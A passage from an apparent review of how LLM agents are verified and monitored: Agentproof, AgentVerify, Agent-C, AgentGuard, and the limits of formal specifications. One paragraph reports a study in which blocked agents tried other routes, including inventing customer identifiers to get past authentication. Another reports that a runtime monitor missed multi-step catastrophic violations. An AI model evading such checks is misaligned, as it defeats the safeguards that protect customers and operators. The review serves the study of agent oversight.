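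Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves with typical defects deliberately included. The tool found structural defects in 5 workflows and a missing human step in 10, though some of those may not need one. They also wrote 15 ordering rules. The search found one violation, a draft email without a human review, that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. The structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. These results show that the tool can find such defects quickly, but not how common they are in real agents.

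Agentproof checks a graph model of the program, which it extracts from the objects in which the developer declares the workflow. It does not examine the code inside each step, so if a step labelled as a language-model call also deletes a file, the graph does not show the deletion. The extractor found every node and edge in 27 test cases, but these used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks. In LangGraph, the extractor recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it could mistake a step called "human_resources_search" for human approval.

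Some of the rules are also weaker than their names. The rule for approving software deployments is

`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

According to the published definition, this rule fails only if a second deployment occurs before an approval. An agent that deploys once and never gets approval satisfies it, and so does one that deploys first and gets approval afterwards. To require approval, the rule would have to forbid `deploy` until `approve` has occurred. The optional stricter version of the structural check similarly requires a human step on every path to a sensitive tool.

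### AgentVerify: recordings of single runs

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) describes a finite-state machine in which the language model is a source of free choices. A person maps events in the agent's code to the machine's roughly 120 states. The properties come from 23 templates about memory, tool calls, calls to external skills and interaction with people. One template requires human approval immediately before any high-risk tool call.

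Model checking this machine would cover every choice the language model could make, but Fang's experiments checked only recordings of single runs, not the program or every path through the machine. Fang ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, in 15 synthetic scenarios, recorded its events and tested whether different methods detected the violations.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AgentVerify, full recording after the run | 86.67% |
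| Separate conditions for each action | 80.00% |
| Hand-written rules during the run | 46.67% |
| AgentVerify, assume-guarantee version | 26.67% |
| Text classifier | 13.33% |
| AgentVerify, runtime monitor | 6.67% |

The first two rows differ by only one scenario out of 15, which is not statistically significant. The last row matters more because the division of work described above relies on run-time enforcement for whatever the check cannot establish. The monitor missed every violation that the annotators had classed as catastrophic. Fang explains that these violations extended over more steps than the monitor's time window. Only the analysis after the run detected them all, and by then any harm would already have happened.

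In one scenario, the formula differs from what its author means. The user asks the agent to delete a temporary report and email a summary to a manager. Fang describes the violation as doing both without human approval in between, but the template forbids any email after a deletion and does not include approval. Asking for approval would therefore not prevent a violation, but sending the email before deleting the file would satisfy the formula.

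Another template states that the agent never gives a deceptive response. The formula is simple, but someone or something has to decide which responses are deceptive. Barke and Murali identify this as a general difference from ordinary software. The basic facts in a specification may depend on the judgement of a fallible model, in which case even an exact search of the formula gives an uncertain answer.

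They also point out that the same run can be logged in several valid ways. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a file twice without releasing it in between, and an agent acquires the file, then delegates the work to a second agent that also acquires it. The run satisfies the rule if the log records the first agent's release before the second agent starts, but violates it if the log records that release after the second agent finishes. Trace inclusion therefore has no definite meaning for such a system until engineers specify exactly when each event counts as having happened.

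### Blocking actions and completing tasks

The evidence about these methods is still weak. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and graded the evidence for nine main claims. Seven received the lowest grade, including the claim about Agentproof's speed, and none received the highest. The survey lists AgentVerify among the methods that check an agent before it runs, which fits AgentVerify's formal description but not its experiments.

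Dantas and colleagues object that static checks need a finite workflow fixed in advance, while most deployed agents form their plans as they go. A graph for such an agent would connect a language-model step to every tool and back, which allows the tools in any order, so nearly every rule about order would fail. Runtime monitors can handle plans formed during the run, but their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

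Blocking unsafe actions may also leave an agent unable to do its job. In one study that the survey describes, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the forbidden actions of customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past authentication. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, and the effect may be much smaller for stronger ones. Nobody has replicated the exact figures.

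A system called Agent-C avoided this problem by steering the model towards a permitted tool call as it writes, instead of blocking a forbidden call afterwards. According to the survey, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks it completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. In the refund agent, the model would request `check_return` straight away instead of repeatedly trying `refund`.

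*AgentGuard* (2025) estimates an agent's risk of failure. It builds a probabilistic model from the agent's observed behaviour, updates it during operation and analyses it with probabilistic model checking. The agent's workflow does not have to be fixed in advance. However, the model may lack rare behaviours that have not happened yet, so it is not an over-approximation of the agent's behaviour.

All these methods need a correct specification. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, translated English descriptions into a formal planning language. The translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but a successful check or AI-written proof does not reveal that a formula is wrong.

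### What does not carry over from BDI agents

AJPF can look up a BDI agent's beliefs, but a language model has no belief store. The information behind its choices is spread across the prompt and the network's weights. A developer can give the agent a file of facts that a verification tool can read, but nothing forces the model to act on them.

Barke and Murali suggest specifications that let an agent act on a claim only if the claim follows from the agent's observable history (its messages, tool results or memory). A further rule would stop the agent from acting on a claim that later evidence contradicts. These rules replace "the agent believes that the item has arrived" with "the log contains a report that the item has arrived". A monitor can check the second statement, but a successful check shows only that the evidence was available, not that the model used it.

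This weakens Fisher and colleagues' defence of belief checks as showing whether an agent chose competently on the information it had. For a BDI agent, AJPF can establish that a belief about an obstacle always leads to an intention to stop. For a language-model agent, the corresponding check shows that the gate blocks a command to drive on after a sensor has reported an obstacle. The vehicle may be equally safe in both cases, but the second result does not show that the agent would have chosen to stop.

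Liveness properties are affected more. AJPF can prove that a follower eventually starts its lane change, under stated assumptions about its environment, because the plans that lead to the lane change are in the code. Once free choices replace the decision-maker, any such proof must assume that the language model makes progress.

The platoon method's timed model would also have to include the time an agent takes to compute. The method's theorem leaves out this delay, but Fang's overhead figures imply that one step of the tested agent takes about a second. The gate could serve as the input-output automaton, since every action passes through it, but the automaton would then describe what the gate permits rather than what the agent is likely to do.

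A fully verified workflow can still produce a wrong decision. Suppose the refund policy excludes items that the customer has broken, and the language model has to judge from photographs whether a cracked screen was damaged in the post. The warehouse has received the item, the order numbers match, and the gate would permit a refund. The workflow's rules allow the model either to pay or to refuse, but only one of these is correct. A BDI agent would have the conditions for this choice in the guard of a plan, where an engineer could read and dispute them, but it would still need something to interpret the photographs. Developers can require a person to approve each decision, and Agentproof can check that every path to the payment includes that step, but it cannot check whether the person looks at the photographs.
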